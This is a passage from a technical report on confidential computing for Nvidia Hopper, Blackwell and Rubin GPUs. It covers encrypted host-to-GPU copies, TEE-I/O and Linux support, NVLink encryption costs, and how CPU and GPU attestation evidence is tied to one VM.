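Adding threads didn't speed up copies in either direction. Copies to the GPU ran at 10.2 GB/s with one or four threads, 7.8 GB/s with eight, and 5.4 GB/s with sixteen. Copies from the GPU stayed at about 10 GB/s regardless of thread count. Asad and Grunseid explain that Nvidia's current software ties each GPU's secure session to one thread on one core. A server can therefore encrypt faster by using more GPUs, each with its own core, but not by assigning more cores to one GPU.

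Small copies have a different bottleneck, a fixed delay that accounts for almost all of their time. A 4 KB copy takes about 31 microseconds, nearly as long as a 64 KB copy. Most of this delay must come from parts of the software or hardware other than cipher setup, which Asad and Grunseid give as the cause. They put cipher setup at 3 to 6 microseconds, and their own figures assign only a tenth of the 4 KB copy's time to encryption. Some of the remaining delay would probably persist with confidential mode off.

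The limit on bulk copying has little effect on a language model in steady use, because the weights and the KV cache stay on the GPU and only a few kilobytes cross the link for each generated token. Slower kernel launches and waits for each token to return add more overhead in this phase, and they depend more on latency than on bandwidth.

### Why published rates differ

Published figures for the same kind of copy range from 3.5 to 15 GB/s:

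| Source and GPU | Kind of copy to the GPU | Mode off (GB/s) | Mode on (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Bulk, one thread | Not given | 10.2 |
| Asad and Grunseid, B200 | Not specified | 51.6 | 3.5 |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | From pinned memory | 55.7 | 4–11 |
| Verma and Drean, B300 | From pageable memory | 19.2 | 15.0 |

Much of the spread comes from the type of memory. A program's memory is normally pageable, meaning the operating system can move it or write it to disk. Pinned memory stays in place, so a GPU can safely read it by DMA. On an ordinary server this makes pinned memory almost three times as fast, and serving software uses it wherever it can.

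In confidential mode, the GPU can't read the VM's private memory even when its pages are pinned in place, so pinning serves no purpose. In Verma and Drean's test, pinned copies were slower than pageable ones, keeping only about a fifth of their normal speed while pageable copies kept 78%. Both kinds of copy pass through a bounce buffer, and Verma and Drean don't know why the pinned ones are slower. Their best guess is that Nvidia hasn't optimised the pinned path for confidential mode. TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for serving language models, has replaced some of its pinned transfers with pageable ones.

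Pinning also causes compatibility problems. According to Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, programs cannot use the CUDA calls that pin memory they have already allocated, and NVIDIA Performance Primitives, one of the company's libraries, may fail because it relies on pinned memory. Software that runs well on an ordinary GPU may therefore need changes, although Nvidia aims for existing programs to run unmodified.

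Memory type doesn't explain all the differences between the measured speeds. Asad and Grunseid report both 10.2 and 3.5 GB/s for copies to a B200 without reconciling them. The lower figure may come from smaller transfers, since speed passes 3.5 GB/s somewhere between 64 and 256 KB in their sweep of transfer sizes, or it may come from pinned memory. Verma and Drean's 15.0 GB/s is above the 13.9 GB/s that one core could encrypt on the B200 server, so their server must have had a faster core or spread the work over several. For large copies on current software, 10 GB/s per GPU is a reasonable planning figure, but a customer whose loading times matter should test their own server.

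### Loading a 400 GB model

Take a model with 400 GB of weights that already sit in the VM's private memory, and divide it equally among eight GPUs. Each GPU receives 50 GB. If all eight copies run at once, loading takes

- 50 ÷ 52 ≈ 1 second at the normal rate of about 52 GB/s per GPU
- 50 ÷ 10 = 5 seconds in confidential mode.

At 3.5 GB/s it would take about 14 seconds. These times assume that the eight copies don't slow one another down. The one-core-per-GPU design makes this plausible, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure eight GPUs loading together. If the GPUs had to take turns, the times would be about 8 and 40 seconds.

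Four extra seconds hardly matter for a model that then runs for days, and reading 400 GB from disk and decrypting it inside the VM may well take longer than either copy. The slow link matters more when data crosses it repeatedly. In the earlier example of an 80-layer model, a conversation of 100,000 tokens can fill 33 GB of KV cache. If serving software moves that cache to the CPU's memory to free GPU memory, fetching it back to a single GPU takes about 3.3 seconds at 10 GB/s, compared with 0.6 seconds at 52 GB/s. Asad and Grunseid advise against moving the cache or streaming weights from the CPU while a confidential model is answering users.

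### Work that spans several machines

Large AI clusters rely on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory without going through the CPU. Confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Nvidia's August 2025 notes list it as incompatible, and Asad and Grunseid found it still unavailable on the B200 in 2026.

Data for a GPU in another machine passes through the CPUs of both machines. The first GPU encrypts the data into a bounce buffer, and a CPU core decrypts it into the VM's private memory. The network card is also outside the VM's protection, so software has to encrypt the data again, for example with TLS, before the card sends it. The second machine's CPU decrypts the data on arrival and re-encrypts it for its GPU, so the CPUs encrypt or decrypt every byte four times. A 400-gigabit network card, a common choice for AI servers, can carry 50 GB/s, but a GPU that sends through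 its bounce buffer can supply only about 10 GB/s.

This especially affects a popular way of serving large models, in which some machines do the prefill and others the decode. Each conversation's KV cache must move from the first group to the second before decoding can start. For the 33 GB cache above, held on a single GPU, the bounce buffer alone adds seconds to the wait for the first token. Training across machines also slows down, since the GPUs exchange gradients at every step. Nobody has published measurements of either case on Blackwell. Asad and Grunseid tested a single server and discuss traffic between machines only in principle.

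The restriction matters more because a confidential VM can use at most eight Blackwell GPUs. A model that needs sixteen GPUs has to run in at least two VMs, and all data they exchange must take this slow path. Developers can still protect such a model, but it would probably run too slowly for frontier training.

### How TEE-I/O replaces the bounce buffer

TEE-I/O removes the need for bounce buffers by making the GPU a trusted part of the VM. The CPU then allows the GPU to access the VM's private memory, and hardware at each end of the PCI Express link encrypts the data crossing it. CPU cores no longer have to encrypt the data or copy it into shared memory.

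TEE-I/O uses three protocols. SPDM identifies the device and creates a secure channel for control messages, IDE encrypts the link, and TDISP controls when the device may enter the VM's trust boundary. The hypervisor still assigns the device and delivers the control messages, but it can't read or forge them. On the CPU side, a trusted component, the TEE security manager, prepares and checks these messages. Intel uses the TDX module for this, the signed software that already manages confidential VMs, and AMD uses its chips' security processor. A matching component in the GPU, the device security manager, responds to the messages.

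Intel (2022) set out the sequence for its processors in a design paper for software developers:

1. **Identify the device.** The CPU's trusted software opens an SPDM session with the device and collects its certificate and measurements. It also keeps a hash of this information so that the VM can later detect any change by the hypervisor.
2. **Encrypt the link.** The TDX module generates IDE keys, installs them in the CPU's PCI Express port and sends them to the device through the SPDM session. Both ends then start encrypting and authenticating their traffic. The same protocol can refresh the keys later.
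3. **Lock the configuration.** The hypervisor sets up the device and has the TDX module send it a TDISP lock request. From then on, the hypervisor can't quietly reconfigure the device while the VM inspects it.
4. **Check and accept.** The VM compares the certificate and measurements with its own policy, reads a report of the locked configuration, and accepts the memory mappings that it considers correct.
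5. **Run.** The VM asks for the device to enter its running state, and direct memory access to private memory begins.

Before accepting the device, the VM must check that the device's identity and firmware are acceptable, that the SPDM session is actually with that device, that the TDX module created all the IDE keys, and that the hypervisor mapped the device as expected. If the VM skipped the SPDM session check, a hypervisor could present a genuine GPU's certificate and connect the VM to a different device.

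TEE-I/O is faster than bounce buffers, but it exposes more of the VM's memory to a faulty or malicious GPU. With bounce buffers, the GPU can access only shared pages, so it can read only what the VM sends it. TEE-I/O also lets it read and alter any private memory that the VM has mapped for it. The VM's security therefore depends more than it does today on the checks made before it accepts the GPU and on the quality of the GPU's firmware.

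TEE-I/O could also bring back direct transfers between GPUs and network cards. Asad and Grunseid expect this on servers where both the GPU and the network card support TDISP, because the VM could then accept both devices into its trust boundary.

### What each part of the server must support

A Blackwell GPU with TEE-I/O in its silicon can't use it alone. According to Intel's design and Nertney and Mandakolathur, every layer of the server has to cooperate:

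| Part | What it has to support |
|---|---|
| CPU | The TEE-I/O extension of its confidential VMs, IDE in its PCI Express ports, and hardware that decides which private memory each device may access |
| GPU | SPDM, at least one IDE stream, the TDISP states, and isolation of the VM's data from everything else |
| PCI Express switch, if there is one | Forwarding IDE traffic without decrypting it |
| Firmware | A TDX module or AMD security-processor firmware with TEE-I/O functions, and matching GPU firmware |
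| Hypervisor and host kernel | Finding capable devices, carrying the SPDM and TDISP messages, setting up IDE and mapping private memory for DMA |
| Guest kernel and GPU driver | Checking and accepting the device, and using private memory for transfers instead of bounce buffers |

Intel's design uses a form of IDE that encrypts traffic all the way from the CPU to the device. A switch between them only forwards the packets, so it has less to do than the other parts, and customers don't need to trust it.

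Google's confidential RTX PRO 6000 machines use plain SEV, but AMD's version of TEE-I/O, SEV-TIO, extends SEV-SNP. Google would have to move the machines to SEV-SNP before they could use TEE-I/O. It's also unclear whether the RTX PRO 6000 supports TEE-I/O, since Nertney and Mandakolathur name only the B100 and B200 when they discuss inline encryption.

### The state of Linux support

Most of the missing software belongs in Linux, which runs on both the hosts and the VMs in these systems. Developers from Intel, AMD, Arm and the RISC-V community are building a common framework called PCI/TSM and adding features in four stages. The first lets the host encrypt the link, the second lets the guest lock and accept devices, the third gives devices direct access to private memory, and the fourth adds device attestation.

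Williams (2025) posted the common code for the first stage on 31 October 2025 in *PCI/TSM*. He judged it ready for linux-next, where developers gather changes for the next release, which was then Linux 6.19. The main kernel included this framework by March 2026, when Intel's developers were building on it. The framework provides only link encryption and does not let a GPU bypass the bounce buffer.

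AMD moved on to the second stage on 25 February 2026. The patches in *PCI/TSM* (Kardashevskiy, 2026) let an administrator inside the VM lock and accept a device by writing to two control files, then load its driver. They also stop Linux from forcing accepted devices to use SWIOTLB. Kardashevskiy wrote that direct access to encrypted memory should then work immediately, but the necessary host code was in AMD's own development tree. The plan leaves the corresponding changes to the main kernel's hypervisor (KVM) and device-memory controls for the third stage.

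Intel was further behind. Its version of TEE-I/O, TDX Connect, still needed a driver for the first stage when Xu (2026) submitted the 31 patches of *PCI/TSM* in late March. The patches cover only link encryption and do not change KVM. Xu aimed for Linux 7.1 but called that target "quite aggressive". The patches also depart from Intel's 2022 design, in which a small helper VM ran the SPDM session. The TDX module now appears to run it directly.

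In June 2026, Verma and Drean were still waiting for TEE-I/O support in Linux and the rest of the software. The February and March patches may have entered the main kernel since then, but together they would not complete the third stage, which direct memory access requires. AMD and Intel could also ship working code in their own kernels before the main kernel has it.

### What Blackwell servers actually used in 2026

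Nertney and Mandakolathur say TEE-I/O on Blackwell is available only to customers with a compatible CPU and "supported firmware and driver releases", but they don't name the releases.

The servers that outside researchers measured in 2026 all used bounce buffers. Verma and Drean tested B300s, and Asad and Grunseid tested B200s, both under Intel TDX with Nvidia's 595.71.05 driver. The B200 server ran Linux 7.0.9, which is newer than the first PCI/TSM code, but Asad and Grunseid report that hardware and driver support for TDISP was "not yet shipping" on their system. Neither group tested Blackwell with AMD processors, where the Linux work was further along.

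Nvidia was still maintaining the bounce-buffer path in August 2026. The driver notes from that month describe a fix for CUDA's timing function "specifically for bounce-buffer CC modes". Before the fix, the function could return negative times in confidential mode. According to the notes, the order in which signals arrive caused the error, and the fix adds synchronisation to correct it. Asad and Grunseid had taken the negative times for a deliberate defence against timing attacks.

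No published benchmark shows how fast a Blackwell GPU copies data with TEE-I/O on. Nvidia says it will be faster than bounce buffers, which is likely because TEE-I/O removes the slowest step, encryption on a single CPU core. How close it comes to the normal 52 GB/s will depend on the IDE hardware at both ends of the link. Until someone measures this on a working system, customers should plan for 10 GB/s. Those who need more should ask their supplier which combination of CPU, firmware, kernel and driver already runs TEE-I/O.

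## Encrypted traffic between GPUs over NVLink

NVLink connects GPUs in the same server directly, so they can exchange data without a bounce buffer. In confidential mode, Hopper leaves this traffic unencrypted, so the switch chips that carry it must be trusted. Blackwell GPUs encrypt the traffic, which removes the need to trust the switches. Encryption reduces bandwidth somewhat and rules out the shortcut of having the switches do part of the GPUs' arithmetic.

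### What crosses the links

With tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, every all-reduce sends activations over NVLink. If the 80-layer model from the earlier example represents each token as 8,192 two-byte numbers, each all-reduce combines 16 KB per token, and the 160 all-reduces needed to generate a token combine 2.6 MB. Reading a 10,000-token prompt also takes 160 all-reduces, but each combines 164 MB, for a total of 26 GB. Someone who recorded the NVLink traffic could add up the eight partial results as the GPUs do, though they might not need to, since the finished totals often cross the links too.

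Weights cross NVLink less often, because in ordinary serving they stay on the GPU that loaded them. But in fully sharded data parallelism, a common training method, each GPU stores only part of the weights and fetches the rest from the others just before it needs them. A tap on unencrypted links during such a run would record the model's weights.

### Hopper's trusted switches

In an HGX server, Nvidia's standard eight-GPU design, the GPUs connect through NVSwitch chips, which pass data between any pair. Protected PCIe mode assigns all eight Hopper GPUs and their four switches to one confidential VM, so no other customer's GPU shares the links, but a customer who needs only two GPUs must take all eight. According to Nvidia's announcement of the mode, attestation measures the configuration of the switches as well as the GPUs. This matters because the switches handle unencrypted data, and one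 with altered firmware could copy it.

Protected PCIe doesn't stop someone from reading data with a probe on the NVLink wiring. Nertney and Mandakolathur don't list NVLink among the buses where an interposer should reveal nothing. The NVLink wires run inside the GPU board instead of through a standard slot, so they are probably harder to tap. Hopper doesn't encrypt the data on these wires, so the data's protection depends on that difficulty.

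### Blackwell's encrypted links

Blackwell GPUs have encryption hardware for their NVLink connections. The sending GPU encrypts the data, the switches forward it, and the receiving GPU decrypts it. According to a reply in the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, the hardware runs at or near the speed of the link. Verma and Drean explain that the switches are now outside the trust boundary, so neither a compromised switch nor a tap on the wiring should expose the activations.

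Encryption also makes it safer for several customers to share the switches. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested such sharing on an eight-GPU B300 server, which has two NVSwitches. Software on the host divides the GPUs into partitions of one, two, four or eight, and takes 10 to 20 seconds to activate each partition. The researchers ran two confidential VMs at the same time, with two GPUs each, and each VM detected only its own pair.

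In a two-GPU VM, copies between the GPUs ran at 510 GB/s, about 45 times the 11 GB/s that a single program could send from the VM to a GPU. With NVLink turned off, Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, fell back to an ordinary network protocol and transferred data at about 0.01 GB/s. Software faults prevented Yin and Wang from running GPU programs in VMs with four or eight GPUs, but Asad and Grunseid ran eight, as did Verma and Drean. Nvidia's container architecture assigns every GPU on a host to one VM, so customers who use it can't use the smaller partitions.

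Little is public about the encryption itself. A customer in the forum thread looked for documentation and found none. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that engines using 256-bit AES-GCM cover all paths into and out of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs. But Protected PCIe leaves Hopper's NVLink traffic unencrypted, so their statement doesn't establish which cipher Blackwell uses on NVLink. It's also unclear how the GPUs agree on keys, how long those keys last, and whether a GPU detects replayed packets.

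The host still controls the switches through Fabric Manager, the Nvidia program that sets up partitions and the switches' routes. Yin and Wang point out that a customer can verify the VM and its GPUs, but not the Fabric Manager software or the routes it set. If data stays encrypted from one GPU to the other, a wrong route only delivers data that the receiver can't decrypt, which amounts to denial of service. The gap would be much more serious if the host could also trick the customer's GPUs into sharing keys with a GPU the host controls. Nobody outside Nvidia can rule that out without details of the key exchange.

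The switches also have to read each packet's destination to forward it. Whoever controls them can probably see how much data each pair of GPUs exchanges, and when. With expert parallelism, that pattern depends on which experts process each token, so it could reveal something about the text.

### Why the switch can no longer do arithmetic

NVSwitches can copy and combine data as well as forward it between GPUs. With multicast, a GPU sends data once and the switch delivers a copy to each of the others. With in-switch reduction, which Nvidia calls NVLink SHARP, the switch adds up the numbers from different GPUs and sends on only the total. Both features speed up all-reduce.

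Without them, GPUs often pass the data around a ring. Each of the *N* GPUs divides its partial result into *N* pieces. In each of the first *N* − 1 steps, it sends one piece to the next GPU and adds the piece it receives to its own copy. Each GPU then holds the finished total for one piece, and another *N* − 1 steps copy the finished pieces to every GPU.

For eight GPUs, the ring takes 2*N* − 2 = 14 steps, while an algorithm that Nvidia built on multicast takes two. Nvidia says its algorithm cuts latency by up to a factor of three. In the ring, each GPU also sends 2(*N* − 1)/*N* = 1.75 times the size of the result. With in-switch reduction, each GPU sends only slightly more than the size of the result, and the switch does the additions instead of the GPU's compute cores.

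A switch can't usefully add numbers encrypted with a cipher like AES-GCM. Suppose two GPUs send 3 and 2 to be added, and the cipher masks these numbers with 5 and 9. The switch receives 3 ⊕ 5 = 6 and 2 ⊕ 9 = 11, which add up to 17. Removing the first mask from 17 gives 20, removing the second gives 24, and removing both gives 29, but the correct sum is 5. Homomorphic ciphers do allow addition on encrypted numbers, but they are far too slow for links that carry hundreds of gigabytes per second.

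According to Asad and Grunseid, confidential mode on Blackwell also blocks multicast, in which a switch copies data to several GPUs. A switch could copy encrypted data without reading it if all the receivers had the same key, so separate keys for each pair of GPUs would explain the block.

NCCL therefore falls back to rings or trees of encrypted transfers between pairs of GPUs. Verma and Drean also describe how software may disable an entire program when multicast is missing, even if the program uses multicast for only a small part of its work. One such program combines an all-reduce with the normalisation that follows it in each layer. Nvidia patched SGLang, which serves language models, so that this combined operation uses ordinary shared GPU memory instead.

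Expert parallelism loses much less from the missing features because it sends different data to different GPUs, so the switch would have no values to sum and little data to copy.

### Does Hopper keep multicast?

Hopper's switches are inside the trust boundary and can read the data they handle, so encryption doesn't prevent them from summing it. Verma and Drean imply that Hopper therefore keeps multicast, and they give this as one reason confidential mode slows multi-GPU work less on Hopper than on Blackwell.

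Nvidia's August 2025 notes contradict them, listing six multicast functions of the CUDA driver as unsupported in Protected PCIe, including the ones that create a multicast group and add GPUs and memory to it. In-switch reduction depends on these groups, so programs could not have used it in that release. Verma and Drean ran a newer driver, which may have lifted the restriction, but they don't report testing multicast on their Hopper server. Without such a test, multicast is a doubtful explanation for Hopper's lower overhead.

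Blackwell's software is less restrictive than Hopper's was about CUDA IPC, which lets separate processes share GPU memory. For Hopper's Protected PCIe mode, the August 2025 notes exclude IPC and allow only NCCL for communication between GPUs. On the B200, Asad and Grunseid used serving software whose own all-reduce relies on IPC, and it worked in confidential mode.

### How much bandwidth encryption costs

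Asad and Grunseid measured traffic between four B200s with confidential mode off and on. The last column follows from their rates:

| Test | Mode off | Mode on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads by copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | −12% |
| Writes by copy engines | 9,292 GB/s | 8,278 GB/s | −11% |
| Writes by copy engines, both directions | 18,471 GB/s | 16,411 GB/s | −11% |
| Reads by compute cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | −18% |
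| Writes by compute cores | 8,591 GB/s | 7,017 GB/s | −18% |
| NCCL all-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | −16% |
| NCCL all-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | −13% |
| Median delay of a short write | 3.7 µs | 14.5 µs | 3.9 times as long |

The rates in the first five rows are higher than one GPU's NVLink connection can carry, so they are probably totals over the 12 sender–receiver pairs that four GPUs can form. If so, the first row works out to about 760 GB/s per pair with the mode off and 670 GB/s with it on. The percentages are the same whether the rates are totals or per-pair figures.

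The NCCL rates that Asad and Grunseid report imply a loss of (185 − 156) ÷ 185 = 15.7% for all-reduce and (149 − 130) ÷ 149 = 12.8% for all-to-all, the operation in which every GPU sends different data to every other. They state a loss of 10% for both, and explain that it is lower than the loss through the copy engines because pipelining overlaps transfers and hides some of the overhead. The calculated losses give little support to that explanation, since both are higher than the loss through the copy engines.

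Encryption may not be responsible for all of the 15.7%. Asad and Grunseid don't say whether NCCL used in-switch reduction when confidential mode was off. If it did, the figure also includes the effect of losing in-switch reduction.

### Where the fixed delay comes from

Confidential mode added 10.8 microseconds to a short write between two B200s. Verma and Drean found a similar delay on eight B300s, and also on eight H200s, the Hopper model with more memory than the H100:

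| | B300 (encrypted NVLink) | H200 (unencrypted NVLink) |
|---|---|---|
| Extra delay per exchange of up to 1 MB | 10–15 µs | 9–13 µs |
| Bandwidth kept on large transfers | 89% | 94% |

The H200s sent unencrypted data and had nearly the same delay, so NVLink encryption can't be the main cause of the delay. Hopper also lost 6% of its bandwidth without NVLink encryption, which suggests that encryption accounts for only about 5 of the 11 percentage points that Blackwell lost. This estimate is rough because the two generations differ in other ways.

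Verma and Drean attribute the delay to the GPU's secure firmware, which they think performs some bookkeeping for each operation between GPUs. Nvidia keeps this firmware closed, so they couldn't confirm this. Kernel launches are another possible cause. The CPU often starts an exchange between GPUs by launching a kernel, and Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode adds about 12 microseconds to each launch on a single B200.

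How to reduce the delay depends on its cause. If it comes from launches, CUDA graphs would remove most of it by replacing many launches with one command, but software can't do much about bookkeeping in the firmware.

One of Asad and Grunseid's results suggests that the slowdown comes from kernel launches. They served a model on eight B200s using CUDA graphs and sent it one request at a time. The model produced about 173 tokens per second with confidential mode off and 177 with it on, or a little under 6 milliseconds per token in both cases. If each token had needed 100 all-reduces and each all-reduce had taken 10 microseconds longer, each token would have taken an extra millisecond, or about 17% longer. Their single runs varied by only about two percentage points, so a slowdown of that size would have been noticeable.

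### Estimating the slowdown

Lost bandwidth slows a model only while the GPUs are waiting for data from each other. Suppose this exposed communication takes up a share *f* of each step with confidential mode off. Transfers that overlap with computation don't count. If confidential mode reduces bandwidth by a fraction *b*, the waiting time grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *b*), and the whole step takes longer by

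*f* × (1/(1 − *b*) − 1)

With *f* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.11, this gives 0.2 × (1/0.89 − 1) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5%. With the corrected all-reduce loss of 15.7% (*b* = 0.157), it gives 3.7%.

The formula omits fixed delays, so it suits prefill and training better than decode. In the 80-layer example, the all-reduces for a 10,000-token prompt handle 26 GB. At the B200 rates, the lost bandwidth adds 26 milliseconds, raising their total time from 142 to about 168 milliseconds. Fixed delays of 10.8 microseconds on each of the 160 all-reduces would add less than 2 milliseconds. For a single generated token, the lost bandwidth adds about 3 microseconds, while the fixed delays could add nearly 2 milliseconds if the software doesn't avoid them.

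### Confidential mode across a whole rack

The GB200 NVL72 and GB300 NVL72 each join 72 Blackwell GPUs in one NVLink network, but the evidence suggests that Blackwell doesn't offer confidential mode across such a rack. That mode would let a developer protect a model that needs more than eight GPUs without slow transfers between machines.

The racks' Grace CPUs are Arm-based, so they have neither Intel TDX nor AMD SEV. Nvidia's list of supported platforms includes neither rack. In its 2026 overview of Blackwell's protections, Nvidia names the RTX PRO 6000, HGX B200 and HGX B300, but no racks.

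Two sources suggest otherwise. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, advertises the GB300 NVL72 with Nvidia confidential computing. In the Nvidia forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, a customer asked whether the feature was missing only from the GB10, a small chip that combines an Arm CPU with a Blackwell GPU, or also from larger chips such as the GB200. The reply was that the lack of support was specific to the GB10.

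The Blackwell GPUs in these racks may well have the necessary hardware, which would make the reply correct. But neither source describes a CPU, driver or attestation process that would bring the whole rack into one protected system. A buyer offered a confidential GB200 or GB300 rack should ask for attestation evidence that covers the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them.

Nvidia makes a much broader claim for the Vera Rubin NVL72. It says that the rack's single security domain includes the links between its chips, and that performance is close to that of an unencrypted system. NVLink-C2C connects the CPU and GPU, both of which come from Nvidia. VentureBeat calls the Rubin rack the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink, which implies that the Blackwell racks lack it. Each Rubin GPU has 3.6 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth, twice as much as each GPU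 in the GB300 rack, so its encryption has to run twice as fast to keep up.

Nvidia announced the feature in January 2026 and planned to have the racks available from partners in the second half of the year, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The independent tests were on Hopper and Blackwell, so they don't measure how fast it runs. Nvidia's description also doesn't make clear whether Rubin's switches can read the encrypted data or only forward it, as Blackwell's do. If the switches could read the data, they could also go back to adding it up for the GPUs, but customers would then have to trust them and check their attestation, as they do with Hopper.

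## Attestation: proving what hardware and software are running

Encrypting the traffic between a confidential VM and its GPUs helps only if the customer knows what hardware and software are running at each end. Attestation provides that evidence, which the CPU and each GPU on a Blackwell server produce separately.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, distinguishes three attestation roles in *RATS Arch & Terms* (2021). An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier judges that evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the verdict to decide whether to trust the attester.

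When a developer sends model weights to a rented server, the attester is the confidential VM with its GPUs, and the relying party is the developer. The verifier can be a service that Nvidia or Intel runs, or the developer's own software. The server's operator should not control the verifier, because the operator could then approve its own machine.

### How a GPU proves its state

Gu and colleagues reconstructed the exchange on the H100:

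1. **Challenge.** The verifier sends a nonce, a fresh random number. The GPU includes it in the signed report, so the operator can't reuse an old one.
2. **Certificates.** The verifier collects a chain of five certificates. The lowest contains the public key that checks the report, and the GPU's fused identity key signs that certificate. Above it are the GPU's identity certificate and three Nvidia certificates, ending with Nvidia's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, because a compromised driver could supply a false one.
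3. **Revocation.** The verifier asks Nvidia's online certificate status (OCSP) service whether Nvidia has withdrawn any certificate in the chain.
4. **Report.** The GPU returns 64 measurement records, which contain hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, along with its driver and firmware versions. The verifier checks the signature and the nonce.
5. **Reference values.** The verifier downloads two reference integrity manifests, Nvidia's signed lists of the expected hashes. One covers the driver version and the other the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card. The verifier checks the manifests' signatures and certificates too.
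6. **Comparison.** The verifier compares each measurement with the allowed values. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

The GPU derives its report-signing key from the fused secret and measurements of its early firmware, so changing that firmware changes the key. The verifier checks that the firmware identity in the certificate matches the one in the report.

The verifier then issues a result, which in Nvidia's format has one overall token and a separate set of claims for each device. According to Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, each set includes whether the nonce and measurements match, whether the certificates are valid, and whether secure boot and debugging are enabled. It also includes the GPU's model, unique identifier and software versions.

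A GPU can fail attestation without having been tampered with. On some Hopper GPUs, Nvidia repairs faulty memory by permanently disabling a channel, which changes the measurements. Nvidia explains in an advisory that older drivers didn't recognise this change as legitimate, so healthy GPUs failed attestation.

### Nvidia's remote service and local verification

Customers can send the evidence to the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which checks it and returns a signed result. They can also run Nvidia's verifier themselves, but Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows that the verifier still relies on the company's manifest and revocation services.

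| | NRAS | Local verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who compares the measurements | Nvidia | Software the customer runs |
| Who supplies manifests and revocation status | Nvidia | Nvidia |
| Whom the customer must trust, besides the chip makers | The people and software that run NRAS | Whoever controls the machine running the verifier |
| What an outage of NRAS does | Stops attestation | Nothing, if Nvidia's other services still work |

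Nvidia's *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* recommends NRAS, the company's remote attestation service. This is reasonable if the alternative is a verifier inside the VM being checked. Nvidia's local tool normally runs there because it both collects and checks the evidence, so a modified VM could falsely report success. But a developer who checks the raw evidence on its own server needs to trust fewer parties than one who uses NRAS. Both methods still require trusting Nvidia, which issues the GPUs' identities and decides which firmware counts as genuine.

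Nvidia says NRAS runs in an attested enclave, but its introduction to the service doesn't explain how customers can check this. The service collects IP addresses and the unique identities of GPUs, so Nvidia can learn which GPUs customers are attesting and from where. Local verification probably doesn't hide this information completely, because the revocation checks include the GPU's own certificate.

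Nvidia's current toolkit, *Attestation SDK C++*, supports storing manifests as local files, which reduces dependence on Nvidia's servers. Customers still need up-to-date revocation information from Nvidia.

### Evidence from the CPU

GPU attestation leaves most of the software unchecked. In the Nvidia forum thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a developer described loading a modified Nvidia kernel driver into a VM and finding that GPU attestation still passed. According to the reply, the "driver" measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and Nvidia's attestation doesn't check the kernel driver directly. A malicious driver could leak the session keys, so the CPU's attestation evidence has to cover the driver.

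On Intel processors, this evidence is a signed TDX quote. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, list its main fields:

- a measurement of the TDX module
- a measurement of the VM's initial contents
- four registers for measurements that the VM adds later
- settings, including whether the VM runs in debug mode
- 64 bytes of data that software in the VM chooses

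The VM's firmware typically uses the four registers to record the kernel and its settings as they load. Software can't overwrite a register. It can only extend it:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ new measurement)

The final value therefore depends on every measurement and their order. If someone changes the kernel, no later entry can restore the expected value.

SEV-SNP reports contain a launch measurement and a similar 64-byte field, but no such registers. The builder of an AMD image therefore has to make the launch measurement cover the kernel, for example by including the kernel's hash in the firmware settings that the processor measures. On either processor, Linux's dm-verity feature can extend the protection to the disk by checking each block against a tree of hashes. If the measured kernel settings contain the top hash, any change to the protected files can be detected.

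Cloud customers should also check who signs the CPU evidence. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* distinguishes reports signed by dedicated hardware from those signed by a virtual TPM, a security chip emulated in software. The VM's confidential-computing technology determines which kind a customer gets. Relying on a virtual TPM's signature may require trusting the cloud provider, which many customers want to avoid.

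### Tying the reports to one VM

Valid CPU and GPU reports can come from different machines. Suppose an operator connects an approved VM to a GPU with vulnerable firmware. When the developer sends a nonce, the operator forwards it to a healthy GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's report with the VM's TDX quote. Both reports are genuine and fresh, but if nothing ties them together, the developer may release its weights to a VM that then loads them onto the vulnerable GPU. According to the news report *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Nvidia's GPU reports aren't tied to a particular VM, and researchers have exploited this by using reports borrowed from other GPUs.

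One remedy uses the 64 bytes that the VM can add to its CPU evidence. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that embeds the GPU's report and details about the machine in this field. A full report is much larger than 64 bytes, so the field can hold only a hash of it. If the operator substitutes another GPU's report, that report's hash won't match the one in the CPU evidence.

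The processor will sign any 64 bytes that the VM supplies, so this method works only if the VM's measured software collects the GPU reports correctly. The CPU is therefore the trust anchor for the whole system, as *C8s* (2026) states in its description of a confidential version of Kubernetes. C8s combines the GPU and CPU evidence and checks them together.

Combining CPU and GPU attestation results doesn't necessarily show that they came from the same VM. Intel's guide to GPU attestation with Intel Trust Authority (2026) describes a service that checks the TDX quote itself, forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS by default, and returns both results in one signed token. The guide describes the client collecting the two pieces of evidence independently, but it doesn't describe any check that they came from the same VM. A developer using this service should put a hash of the GPU evidence in the TDX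 quote and check that hash separately.

Intel also offers GPU-only attestation, which it doesn't consider a complete solution. Its Python client generates the nonce itself in this case, so a remote relying party can't be sure that the report is fresh. A dishonest client could resend an old report with its original nonce.

Nvidia's public descriptions are inconsistent about how much NRAS checks. In a 2026 overview, Nvidia says the service verifies a bundle of GPU and CPU evidence, but its list of GPU claims includes no CPU measurements. A developer shouldn't assume that an NRAS result covers the VM.

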